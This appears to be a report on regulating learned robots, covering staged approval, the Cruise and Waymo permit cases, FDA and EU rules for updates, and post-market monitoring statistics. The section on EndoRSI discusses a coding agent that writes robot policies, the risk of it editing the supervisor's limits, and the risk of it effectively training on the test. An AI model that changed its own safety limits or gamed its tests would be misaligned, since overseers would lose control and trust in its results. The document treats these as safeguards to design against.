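The two lists together contain 46 different hazards, so about four are probably still missing. The calculation doesn't identify them, but it gives the assessor a reason to ask for more work. The estimate assumes that the teams think independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams consist of engineers without small children, they will tend to miss the same hazards, and more than four will be missing.

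## Staged approval: permission that widens as evidence accumulates

Under staged approval, the regulator first permits a few robots, in easy settings or under supervision, and widens the permission once the maker has gathered evidence that the regulator specified in advance. Starting with a few matters because, if the safety case omits a hazard, somebody will probably discover it by living with the robot, and fewer people will get hurt if only 20 homes have one.

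In 2017, David Danks and Alex John London, two ethicists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed regulating driverless cars and other autonomous systems this way, much as governments regulate drugs. Rea, in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, describes their stages:

1. The maker tests the system in simulation, across varied landscapes and climates, to learn how it makes decisions in many contexts. This corresponds to the laboratory and animal work that comes before a drug trial.
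2. If it performs acceptably, the maker introduces it into a few real environments with trained human "co-pilots".
3. If those trials succeed, the maker tests under permits while the regulator monitors the results and eases restrictions as the system meets its goals.
4. Monitoring continues after full approval.

Danks and London argued that road safety law requires checks on a car's mechanical parts and a license for its driver, but leaves nobody to evaluate a system that is both car and driver. London added that the public won't get the benefits of such cars without credible assurance that they are safe.

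For the laundry robot, the stages might be a simulator, then a mock flat, then 20 homes with an operator holding a stop button, then 200 homes without an operator. The regulator would still have to decide how well the robot must do at each stage and how much larger the next stage may be.

### The surgeons' version

Since 2009, surgeons have had a staged scheme called IDEAL, named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains why they didn't simply copy drug trials. An operation's outcome depends on the surgeon, the technique keeps changing during early use, and surgeons and patients often have preferences too strong to accept random assignment.

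*The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* describes a staged process in which surgeons first try a new idea on fewer than ten carefully selected patients, then develop it on a few more. Later stages cover learning, formal assessment and long-term surveillance. The framework's version for robots adds a stage 0 for preclinical work, where the gallbladder robot that operated on pig organs would belong. In its early stages, researchers should document every change to the device and evaluate any AI systematically, according to *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*.

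IDEAL is a research framework, so a maker can sell a robot without completing the framework's stages. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that surgeons had evaluated most robots only up to the exploration stage. The exception was Intuitive, maker of the da Vinci, which had more than 20 years to collect long-term results. The chair of IDEAL suggested that competition between companies can drive hospitals to adopt robots before anyone has fully evaluated them. Danks and London's scheme would prevent this, because the maker couldn't move to the next stage without permission.

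Neither scheme specifies how many operations each stage needs. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to medical AI, argues against a fixed number of patients, because an algorithm trained on millions of old records may still have no evidence from live use. It suggests considering factors such as how rare the outcome is and how much the hospitals vary. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, propose trials in several phases, monthly reports and automatic shutdown triggers for surgical systems that can start an irreversible action by themselves. Their table leaves the minimum number of operations as a placeholder, "X".

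### How large the next stage can be

The bound for a clean record gives a way to fill in the X. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the next stage has k times as many runs, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as

kn × 3/n = 3k

After 300 clean runs, a robot could still fail about 30 times in a stage of 3,000 runs, though most robots with that record would do better. Someone who began with no opinion about the failure rate would expect about ten failures and give the robot only a 9% chance of finishing the stage without any.

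Whether 30 is too many depends on what a failure is. Thirty dropped shirts would hardly matter. If a failure means that the gripper closes on a hand, the regulator can reduce the expected number of serious injuries in several ways:

expected serious injuries ≤ 3k × (1 − s) × v

Here s is the share of failures that a human operator stops in time, and v is the share of the rest that cause a serious injury. Suppose an operator would stop nine in ten failures, and one in ten of the others would seriously injure someone. Limiting the grip force might reduce v to one in 100.

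| Next stage, after 300 clean runs | Failures, at the bound | Serious injuries, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs, no operator | 30 | 3 |
| 3,000 runs with an operator | 30 | 0.3 |
| 300 runs, no operator | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3,000 runs, no operator, weaker grip | 30 | 0.3 |

The last three plans carry the same risk but produce different evidence. If all goes well, the short stage gives the maker 600 clean runs and a bound of 0.5%. The stage with the weaker grip lowers the bound to about 0.1%, but that is weak evidence if the maker then restores the full grip. The stage with an operator is the hardest to interpret, because the operator won't be there after sale.

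Small stages are safer but slow. A maker that starts from 300 clean runs and doubles its total at every stage needs 14 stages to reach 3 million. If each stage is instead ten times as large as everything before it, the maker needs only four. At three months per stage, the first plan takes three and a half years and the second takes one year.

The regulator can also limit harm by controlling how fast the runs happen. Ten robots doing ten runs a day would take a month to complete 3,000 runs. If the maker hears of the first failure within a day and stops the fleet, only about 100 more runs will have happened, with perhaps one more failure. But 300 robots doing ten runs each would finish the whole stage in a day, before anyone could react. A cap on fleet size can therefore protect people better than a cap on total runs.

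All of this assumes that the next stage resembles the last. If it adds homes with glass doors, the first 300 runs provide no evidence about them, and the figure of 3k doesn't apply. It would be sensible to widen one thing at a time (the number of robots, the settings or the freedom from supervision) so that the cause of any increase in failures is obvious.

### When to stop

A stopping rule has to allow for bad luck. Suppose the regulator would accept a minor failure in one run per 1,000. A robot that exactly meets this limit will fail about three times in a stage of 3,000 runs. A rule that ends the stage at the first failure would stop this robot 95% of the time, while one that ends it at the seventh would do so only about 3% of the time. The seventh-failure rule would still stop a robot that fails in 1% of its runs after about 700 runs.

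Serious injuries, such as a crushed hand, need a separate stopping rule, probably a pause after the first one. The stopping rule should also specify whether an operator's intervention counts as a failure. Otherwise, a maker could report a stage without failures even though operators prevented 50 accidents. The rule should set deadlines for reporting failures and for stopping the robots, and it should normally apply to every robot that runs the same policy. It should also specify what evidence would let the stage resume and who will judge that evidence. The maker shouldn't be able to exempt a failure afterwards as a special case, because the rule would then rarely stop a stage.

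### California's permits

California approves driverless vehicles in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can finally apply to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy. Under new rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, a company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

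Fifty thousand miles is enough to find common problems but provides little evidence about injuries. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its areas have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A driverless car that was just as dangerous would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. Completing that distance without one would rule out only injury crash rates more than about 16 times the human rate. The decision to deploy therefore rests mainly on the safety case.

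Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules leave its requirements unchanged (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The two agencies' decisions can come months apart. In November 2025, the DMV widened the area where Waymo may operate (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). In August 2026, the commission approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a wider area and a new vehicle in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

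Driverless trucks are at the first stage. California used to exclude vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also narrow a company's permission without suspending the whole permit, by limiting the size of its fleet or restricting where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles can drive.

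### The Cruise collision

In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing because it had concluded that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting, a claim the company initially disputed. In 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal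 case that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The stages failed to reveal the fault beforehand. The supervised stage could hardly have shown what the software would do after a crash, because a safety driver takes over at that point. The driverless test stage could have shown it, but only if such a crash had happened. If the same sequence of events occurs once in 5 million miles, a 50,000-mile stage has a 1% chance of including it.

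The staged permits worked better at limiting harm. The DMV could take every driverless Cruise car off California's roads within a day, while the company kept its permit to test with safety drivers. This was possible because Cruise owned the whole fleet and needed a permit to run it. A regulator that wanted to do the same with 10,000 laundry robots would need a way to make the maker disable them remotely, because they would be in other people's homes.

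The three weeks between the crash and the suspension show how much staged approval relies on honest reporting. A company whose next permit depends on a clean record has a strong reason to leave out the worst part of an accident. Regulators can reduce the temptation by requiring complete recordings, including what happened after the first impact, and by treating concealment as grounds for suspension even if the accident alone wouldn't justify one.

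### How Waymo lost the freeways

Waymo's trouble with road works is a milder case. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 reported incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways and filed a recall covering nearly 4,000 cars (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

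On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Potter reports both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

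Waymo described the episodes as largely isolated and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. It also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV's order doesn't apply. Rides on ordinary streets continue, and the company may still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

This seems to be roughly how staged approval should work. The DMV withdrew permission for the part of the operational domain where the cars kept failing and left it in place where Waymo has strong evidence. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so its 271.3 million miles provide no evidence about freeway driving. The DMV also acted before anyone was injured, based on a type of event that happened often enough to be counted.

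The earlier return to the freeways looks less successful, because a similar failure occurred within about three months. Before the cars go back, the DMV wants proof that they can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has given no timetable. Construction zones can be tested numerically, because Waymo could set up closures on a track or drive through real ones with a specialist. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need to test them on 299 varied closures without an error.

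### What supervised stages leave out

When an operator takes over to prevent an accident, the maker can't observe whether the robot would have caused one. Suppose operators take over in 20 of the laundry robot's 3,000 runs. If all 20 would have ended in an injury, the robot's injury rate without an operator is one in 150 runs. If only one would have, the rate is one in 3,000. The maker can simulate what the robot would have done next, but the accuracy of the result depends on the simulator.

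Operators can also miss failures. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Attention tends to fade when nothing happens for hours, so the share of failures that operators catch may fall as the robot improves. A regulator that assumes operators catch 90% of failures should ask the maker to measure the share, perhaps by staging harmless faults without warning the operators.

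Supervision also tends to make families more careful, so they may start reaching into the basket only after the technician has left.

One alternative is to run the policy silently. It receives the camera images and proposes actions while a person does the work, so its mistakes put nobody at risk. *From scanner to scalpel* treats this as a separate kind of evidence from live use. For a surgical robot, researchers could compare where the policy would have put each clip with where the surgeon put it. But this doesn't test how the policy responds to the results of its own actions, which is also why scores on recorded demonstrations are misleading.

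The first unsupervised stage should be small, however long the supervised stage lasted, because clean supervised runs provide almost no evidence about failures that an operator would have interrupted.

### Real-world tests in the EU

The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 added a form of supervised stage to the AI Act. Under a new Article 60a, member states may allow makers to test high-risk AI under real-world conditions in products such as machinery and vehicles before those products meet all the usual requirements. The purpose of the tests must be to check whether the AI meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A state that allows this must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The maker and the national authority must agree on a test plan.

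The new article also applies most of the AI Act's existing safeguards for real-world tests. A test may last up to six months, extendable by another six, and qualified people must oversee it. The article omits the existing condition that people can reverse or disregard the AI system's decisions. That condition makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, but a robot that has already injured someone could not meet it.

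A year of testing won't produce much evidence about serious injuries. A hundred robots working two hours a day would run for 73,000 hours, and if they caused no serious injuries, that would support an upper bound of about one per 24,000 hours. The article also doesn't create stages of permission like California's. A maker can skip the test, and passing it doesn't bring wider permission, because the ordinary conformity assessment comes next. The laundry robot's folding policy may not qualify for the test, since it probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

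### People who never agreed to take part

Drug trials put mainly volunteers at risk. The women in San Francisco and Tempe had not agreed to any test, and there was no practical way to ask them. The AI Act requires informed consent from the "subjects" of a real-world test, but it defines subjects as people who participate. That clearly includes the family that tries out a laundry robot, but it's doubtful whether it includes a neighbour's child who comes to play.

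Tests on public roads would be impossible if every bystander had to consent, so bystanders need some other protection. The most defensible condition is probably that the test adds no more risk for them than the activity it replaces. A robotaxi can be compared with a taxi, but a laundry robot replaces a chore that almost never hurts a visitor, so its early stages would need an operator or a rule that keeps visitors out of the room.

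Bystanders can also have a say through public bodies. California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials order driverless vehicles out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. This is less control than San Francisco's officials wanted in 2023, when they opposed the expansion and the state commission overruled them.

### Doubts about approval on the FDA model

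Some proposals would apply FDA-style approval to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define such approval as compulsory testing combined with a veto, so that the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go on. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet. Robots are somewhere in between:

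| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable thing to approve | A molecule | Others can modify a model after release | The body is stable; the policy may not be |
| Companies that the regulator can identify | A registered sponsor | Possibly many small developers | Usually a known maker, though the policy may come from a supplier |
| Harms with known measures | Liver damage, for example | Some that nobody has imagined | Injuries are easy to count, but the list of causes is open-ended |
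| Tests that the regulator can observe | Registered trials | Often internal and poorly documented | Road tests are visible; laboratory tests are not |
| Unapproved products that are easy to detect | Mostly | Hard if many can build them | Easy for taxis, hard for a cheap arm running a downloaded policy |

A frontier model may be dangerous before release because someone could steal it, so a regulator that acts only at release may act too late. This concern hardly applies to robots. An unreleased laundry robot, for example, endangers mainly the people in the laboratory.

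Carpenter and Ezell's doubt that tests will catch harms nobody imagined applies fully to robots. They compare AI testing to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. A test of household robots could easily omit a cat in the laundry basket. But a robot usually hurts people one at a time, so a small first stage can reveal a hazard while few people are hurt. Carpenter and Ezell worry that the worst outcomes of frontier AI would be hard to recover from, which would make learning from early failures a much worse plan.

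They also describe an incentive that helps the FDA. Drug companies make most of their money from new products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Waymo is in a similar position each time it wants to enter a new city. The incentive is weaker for a start-up with one robot and a year's funding, and it didn't make Cruise candid, even though Cruise needed more permits.

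The drug system is weakest after approval, which is a problem for any plan to gather missing evidence later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A robot regulator could avoid some of these failures by issuing permits that expire unless the maker supplies the evidence, so that the maker rather than the public bears the consequences of delay.

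## Updates: when a retrained robot needs a new approval

Test results and service hours describe only one version of a policy. If the maker of the laundry robot retrains it to stop putting towels on the stove, nobody can tell from the new weights what else has changed, such as whether the robot now swings the towels past the stove at the height of a child's face.

Suppose version 1 has worked for 3 million hours without seriously injuring anyone, which is enough to show a rate below one injury per million hours at 95% confidence. Those hours say something about version 2 only if the two injury rates are linked. The simplest link is an assumption that the update multiplied the rate by no more than k. If version 2 injures people r times per hour, version 1 must then have done so at least r/k times per hour, and the two clean records together rule out rates above r when

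T₁/k + T₂ = 3/r

Here T₁ and T₂ are the hours each version has worked. If the update can't have made the robot more dangerous, k is 1 and all 3 million of version 1's hours count. If it could have doubled the rate, k is 2, those hours count as 1.5 million, and version 2 needs 1.5 million clean hours of its own. If k is 10, version 2 needs 2.7 million.

Measuring k directly would take millions of hours on both versions. A maker could estimate it from common failures, such as dropped shirts, but an update might halve the number of dropped shirts by making the robot grip harder.

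Dividing the record by cause of injury is more defensible. Tests of stopping distance and grip force remain valid if the update doesn't change the supervisor. Operating hours from before the update also remain good evidence about the brakes and sensors, unless the new policy puts more strain on them. Evidence about harm the robot can cause while staying within the supervisor's limits, such as by putting a towel on the stove, has to be collected again.

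Frequent updates make this worse. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working two hours a day, needs 150 days to accumulate 3 million hours. If the maker retrains the policy every three months, no version reaches that total.

### The FDA's change control plan

American device law was written for products that change little. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes that need review. In 2022, Congress allowed makers to submit a change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can release the updates in the plan without a new submission.

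FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
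- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and how the maker will control the risks.

According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the plan must also specify whether updates install automatically or manually and whether every device gets the same update.

The December 2024 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* describes the tests in detail. The maker should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the last version. If the maker compared it only with the last version, and each update could be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could lower a success rate from 95% to 85% without failing a test. Where software drives hardware, the maker should also test the effect on the hardware.

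If a version misses its pass mark, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a camera cable has come loose, but a maker could also use the exception to explain away a bad result.

A significant change needs a new submission if the plan doesn't list it or if the maker departs from the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of a patient monitor plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and may do so under the plan. If the retrained model turns out to predict a crisis before it begins, the maker can't advertise this without a new submission. In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes the change it had planned, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the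 one in the protocol.

Updates must stay within the device's intended use, and most changes to the plan itself need review. Although the guidance isn't binding, a maker that deviates from an authorised plan can face seizure of its products or a court injunction.

### A plan for a suturing robot

Take a hypothetical robot that stitches bowel under a surgeon's supervision, with a learned policy that guides the needle. In service, 4% of its stitches turn out too loose, mostly in thin tissue. The maker wants to retrain the policy on new demonstrations, and its plan might look like this:

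| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the policy on more demonstrations in thin bowel, with the same arms, camera, needle and thread; at most two updates a year, identical for all hospitals |
| Modification protocol | Test on the real robot with tissue from animals not used in training; halve the share of loose stitches; tear tissue no more than one percentage point more often than the original version or the last one |
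| Impact assessment | Pulling tighter may tear tissue or cut off its blood supply; higher forces may wear the needle driver |

Showing that loose stitches have fallen from 4% to 2% would take about 1,140 stitches per version, by the formula for comparing two success rates. If both versions really tear the tissue in 1% of stitches, the test for tears needs about 1,220 per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is within the margin. Stitches in the same piece of bowel also tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 stitches per piece and a modest correlation of 0.1, the tear test would need about 3,500 stitches per version, in nearly 180 pieces.

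Even then, a margin of one percentage point would let the tear rate double. A surgeon might well reject that trade, since a torn bowel can be more dangerous than a stitch that someone notices and redoes. The FDA would have to settle the margin when it authorises the plan, because the maker applies the margin afterwards without the FDA.

The maker would clearly need a new submission for the robot to stitch arteries instead of bowel. It would very probably also need one to let the policy decide where the stitches go if the surgeon had decided before. The maker could have included a new type of needle in the plan, with its own tests, but it can't add one later as part of the retraining.

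### Robots that already have a plan

The FDA has authorised such plans for robots, though for much narrower changes. In June 2025, it cleared one for Moon Surgical's Maestro, a robot with two motorised arms that hold a camera and instruments during keyhole surgery (FDA, 2025). Its ScoPilot feature uses a trained model to find instruments in the video, and moves the camera to follow one when the surgeon asks. The plan lets the company retrain this model to recognise instruments more accurately and across more brands, and to add cautery hooks, which cut or seal tissue with heat. Each update must pass the same tests used for the instruments already cleared, and a Moon employee installs it.

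This is a precedent because a learned model helps determine how a robot arm moves inside a patient. But the model identifies objects, which testers can score on recorded video, and the surgeon still does the cutting. The two changes in the FDA's summary are also much more modest than the company's description of the plan. In the company's announcement, carried in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*, an executive said the plan allowed the company to "continuously expand what ScoPilot can do".

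The ROSA Shoulder robot, which guides instruments during joint replacement, got a plan in May 2026. The plan covers only compatibility with four more implant systems, according to *ROSA® Shoulder System* (2026), Innolitics' copy of the FDA's documents. The FDA's record for the da Vinci SP, which it cleared in December 2025, lists no authorised plan (FDA, 2025).

Neither the Maestro's plan nor the ROSA's covers retraining a policy that cuts or stitches by itself, and FDA is still working out how to evaluate such robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reported new draft guidance in September. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a workshop on 2 and 3 December to hear from makers, doctors and patients about the benefits and risks.

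### Planned and substantial changes in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, don't count as substantial.

The EU's medical device law has no such exemption. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the maker must tell its notified body about any change that may affect safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether to assess the whole device again or only the change. A device that learns continuously could in principle need an endless series of assessments. The law also requires software to be repeatable. If that means giving the same output every time, a device that keeps learning can't meet the requirement.

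Two EU advisory groups have recommended reading the laws together, so that a change planned under the AI Act wouldn't count as a change under the device law either. Their guidance isn't binding. Hogan Lovells doubts that all notified bodies will follow it, because they tend to be strict and could be liable for skipping a legally required assessment. The EU also hasn't yet issued guidance on what a plan must contain. The AI Act's high-risk rules won't apply to products until August 2028, so for now a maker of surgical robots would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

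The laundry robot comes under the Machinery Regulation instead, which defines "substantial modification" differently. There, it means a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk serious enough to need certain new protective measures. Retraining that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot's behaviour. Robots sold with the new version must still meet the safety requirements, but the definition gives little protection to families who already own a robot. Unlike the FDA's scheme, the regulation also exempts planned changes without requiring an outside body to approve the plan.

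Cars have more developed rules. Under UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the change affects anything covered by the type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which can extend the approval or require more tests. The car must also be able to restore the previous software or reach a safe state if an installation fails. This doesn't protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse, which is the more likely problem with a learned policy.

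### Updates written by a program

All these rules assume that people make the updates, and fairly slowly. In *EndoRSI*, published in October 2026, a coding agent built on the language model Qwen3.7-Max wrote and revised the policies that steered an endoscope. People set the goal, authorised the trials, judged the outcomes and held the emergency stop. Each trial used one fixed policy, and the agent had no connection to the camera or motors while the robot was armed. Between trials, the agent studied the results and prepared the next version.

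The first policy for inserting the endoscope looked sound on recorded data. On the real robot, it typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds, and the operator had to use the emergency stop in all 16 attempts. The agent then developed a different design over four generations, and these got the endoscope through a 10-millimetre opening in a silicone model in 2, 8, 14 and 17 of 21 attempts, respectively.

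The overall improvement is far too large to be luck, but the last step, from 14 to 17, could easily be. The written instructions also changed between generations, and the settings that scale and smooth the robot's movements changed after the first generation. *EndoRSI* therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from retraining.

A change control plan for such a system would have to list everything the agent may edit. "Retraining" is too narrow a description if the agent can also rewrite instructions or speed up the motors. The plan should prevent the agent from changing the supervisor's limits, and identify each candidate by a fingerprint of its complete software so that nobody can alter it unnoticed between the test and the release. The first physical runs should be slow and away from people, because the lunge would appear in those runs.

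The chance of approving a bad update also grows with the number of candidates tested. A maker that releases an update every week tests 52 a year. If every candidate failed in 1% of runs, and each needed 299 clean runs to pass, the chance that at least one would pass is 93%. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole year, each candidate would need 692 clean runs. At ten minutes per run, testing would occupy one robot continuously for nearly five days each week.

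Even this assumes that the agent learns nothing from the tests. An agent that reads the details of each failure and uses them to write the next version is in effect training on the test. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. For a coding agent, the best answer is probably to use two sets of test scenes. The agent could study the first set freely, but would learn only whether it had passed or failed the second, which the maker would regularly replace.

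The agency is willing to consider plans for updates that install automatically, and suggests that makers define boundaries for them. For a robot, a person should still authorise each release, at least until there is a record of how often these updates go wrong. That person must also have time to examine the evidence, which they would not have if they were approving 50 candidates in an afternoon.

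### Finding regressions before everyone has the update

A regression is something that worked in the old version and fails in the new one. Makers check for regressions by running a fixed suite of tests that every version must pass, including tests that re-create each failure they have already fixed.

Stochastic behaviour makes it harder to tell whether an update has changed a robot's performance. When Cowling tested the same models twice on the same ball placements, a third of the outcomes changed without any retraining, so a single changed result is weak evidence that an update had an effect. If an update makes the robot fail 30% of the time in a scene it used to handle, one run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have a 3% chance. Running 200 scenes ten times each would take one robot two weeks.

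Replaying recorded scenes is much faster, but its scores can be misleading. In *EndoRSI*, a program that just repeated the operator's previous action, without using the image, had a lower error than the trained policies.

In silent parallel running, version 2 proposes movements in real homes while version 1 controls the robot, and the robot saves the moments when the two clearly disagree. In one week, 10,000 robots would cover 140,000 hours. If the versions disagree seriously once per 1,000 hours, the maker gets a manageable 140 recordings to examine. But the robot needs enough computing power for both models, and its owner has to accept that strangers may see the recordings. As with any silent run, a fault that develops over several steps may stay hidden.

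After that, the maker can release the update gradually. If 100 randomly chosen robots run version 2 for a week without an injury, their 1,400 hours rule out only injury rates above about one per 470 hours. If another 1,000 robots run it for four weeks without an injury, the bound falls to about one per 19,000 hours, which is enough to catch a badly broken update. The robots still running version 1 serve as a control group, so the maker won't blame the update for a problem that winter light causes in both versions.

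Rollback returns robots to the previous version, along with any fault the update was meant to fix. It works quickly only if that version is still on the robot and the maker has set criteria beforehand for when to roll back. The FDA asks makers whether they have such criteria and how they will track injuries separately for each update.

### When the fix is urgent

Careful testing delays an update, and if the update fixes a dangerous fault, people may get hurt in the meantime. Suppose a fault in the 10,000 laundry robots seriously injures someone once per 100,000 hours of use, which is once every five days across the fleet. Six people would be seriously injured during a month of testing the fix.

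Releasing the update at once is also risky. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it contains a new fault ten times as dangerous as the old one, and that the maker needs ten days to notice and roll back. The new fault would injure 20 people in those ten days, and the old one would injure another four in the rest of the month. A 10% chance of 24 injuries gives an expected 2.4, so releasing the update untested looks better than waiting. Waiting looks better if the chance of a bad update is above 25%, but a maker in a hurry is poorly placed to estimate that chance.

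But the laundry robot's maker could instead switch the robots off for a month, which would injure nobody. The case for rushing out a retrained policy, even as the remedy in a recall, is strong only for robots that people can't easily do without, such as one that lifts a disabled person out of bed.

In those cases, the maker can often restrict the robot while testing the real fix. It could slow the arms, forbid one task or require a carer to be present. Engineers can check a new speed limit in days, because the supervisor enforces it. Restrictions need some testing too, since a robot barred from the kitchen might stop in the doorway and block it.

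A change control plan could authorise a few such restrictions for immediate release and still require the full protocol for retrained policies. The maker would have to include this in the plan from the start. Under the FDA's rules, a maker that skips the planned tests in an emergency has departed from its plan, and will probably need a new submission for the update it was trying to speed up.

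## Post-market monitoring: what it detects, how fast and what it misses

Once the laundry robot is on sale, a failure can lead to a remedy only if it gets through six steps:

1. The failure happens.
2. Somebody notices it. A toddler with a bruised hand may not be able to explain it, and the robot may have no record of touching anyone.
3. Somebody reports it. Many owners would blame themselves, or simply return the robot.
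4. The maker classifies it correctly. A support worker who logs a trapped finger as "user error" removes it from the safety figures.
5. An analyst compares the count with exposure. Ten trapped fingers in a million hours and ten in a thousand hours are very different findings.
6. Someone with the authority to act does so.

Failures can go unnoticed, unreported or misclassified, and these losses compound. If people notice 50% of failures and report 20% of those, and the maker classifies 80% of the reports correctly, only 8% of failures reach the analyst. That share can also change. For example, a news story about trapped fingers could triple the number of reports even though the robot is as safe as before.

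### How long a worse failure rate takes to show

Take a fleet of 1,000 robots, each used for 2,000 hours a year, so that the fleet logs 2 million hours annually. Suppose an update triples the rates of both minor and severe failures:

| | Minor failures | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per million hours | Rises from 10 to 30 | Rises from 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Failures per year | Rise from 20 to 60 | Rise from 0.2 to 0.6 |
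| Chance of a year with none, after the update | Practically zero | 55% |
| Time needed to detect the change | About seven weeks | About 13 years |

The last row assumes a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a nearly 80% chance of detecting a real tripling of the failure rate. The test must run long enough to expect about 2.6 failures at the normal rate, and it raises the alarm if there are six or more. If only 8% of failures reach the analyst, the seven weeks become about 20 months.

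A fleet of 100,000 robots would reveal the tripling of severe failures in seven weeks, instead of the 13 years needed with the small fleet. But with either fleet, about eight people would be severely injured before the increase was detected, and five of them would have escaped injury without the fault.

An increase in minor failures can be just as hard to detect if it occurs in only a few homes. If the update triples minor failures in 1% of homes, the fleet's total rises from 20 a year to 20.4.

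### An alarm rule and its false alarms

A maker doesn't know when a failure rate will change, so it needs a rule that it can apply every week. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + k × ln(r₁/r₀) − (r₁ − r₀) × T)

Here k is the number of failures that week, T the hours the fleet worked, r₀ the normal failure rate and r₁ the rate the maker wants to detect. For the minor failures above, each failure adds 1.10 to the score and each week subtracts 0.77. On average, the score falls by about 0.35 a week at the normal rate and rises by about 0.50 a week if the rate triples. It can't go below zero, so a long good record can't push it low enough to hide a new fault.

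The maker raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. In theory, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h weeks. With h at 6.3, that is more than ten years, and the rule takes about 12 weeks to detect a tripling. Lowering h to 4 cuts the delay to about eight weeks, but the guaranteed average time between false alarms falls to about a year. A maker that tracks 100 kinds of failure separately could get ten false alarms a year even with h at 6.3.

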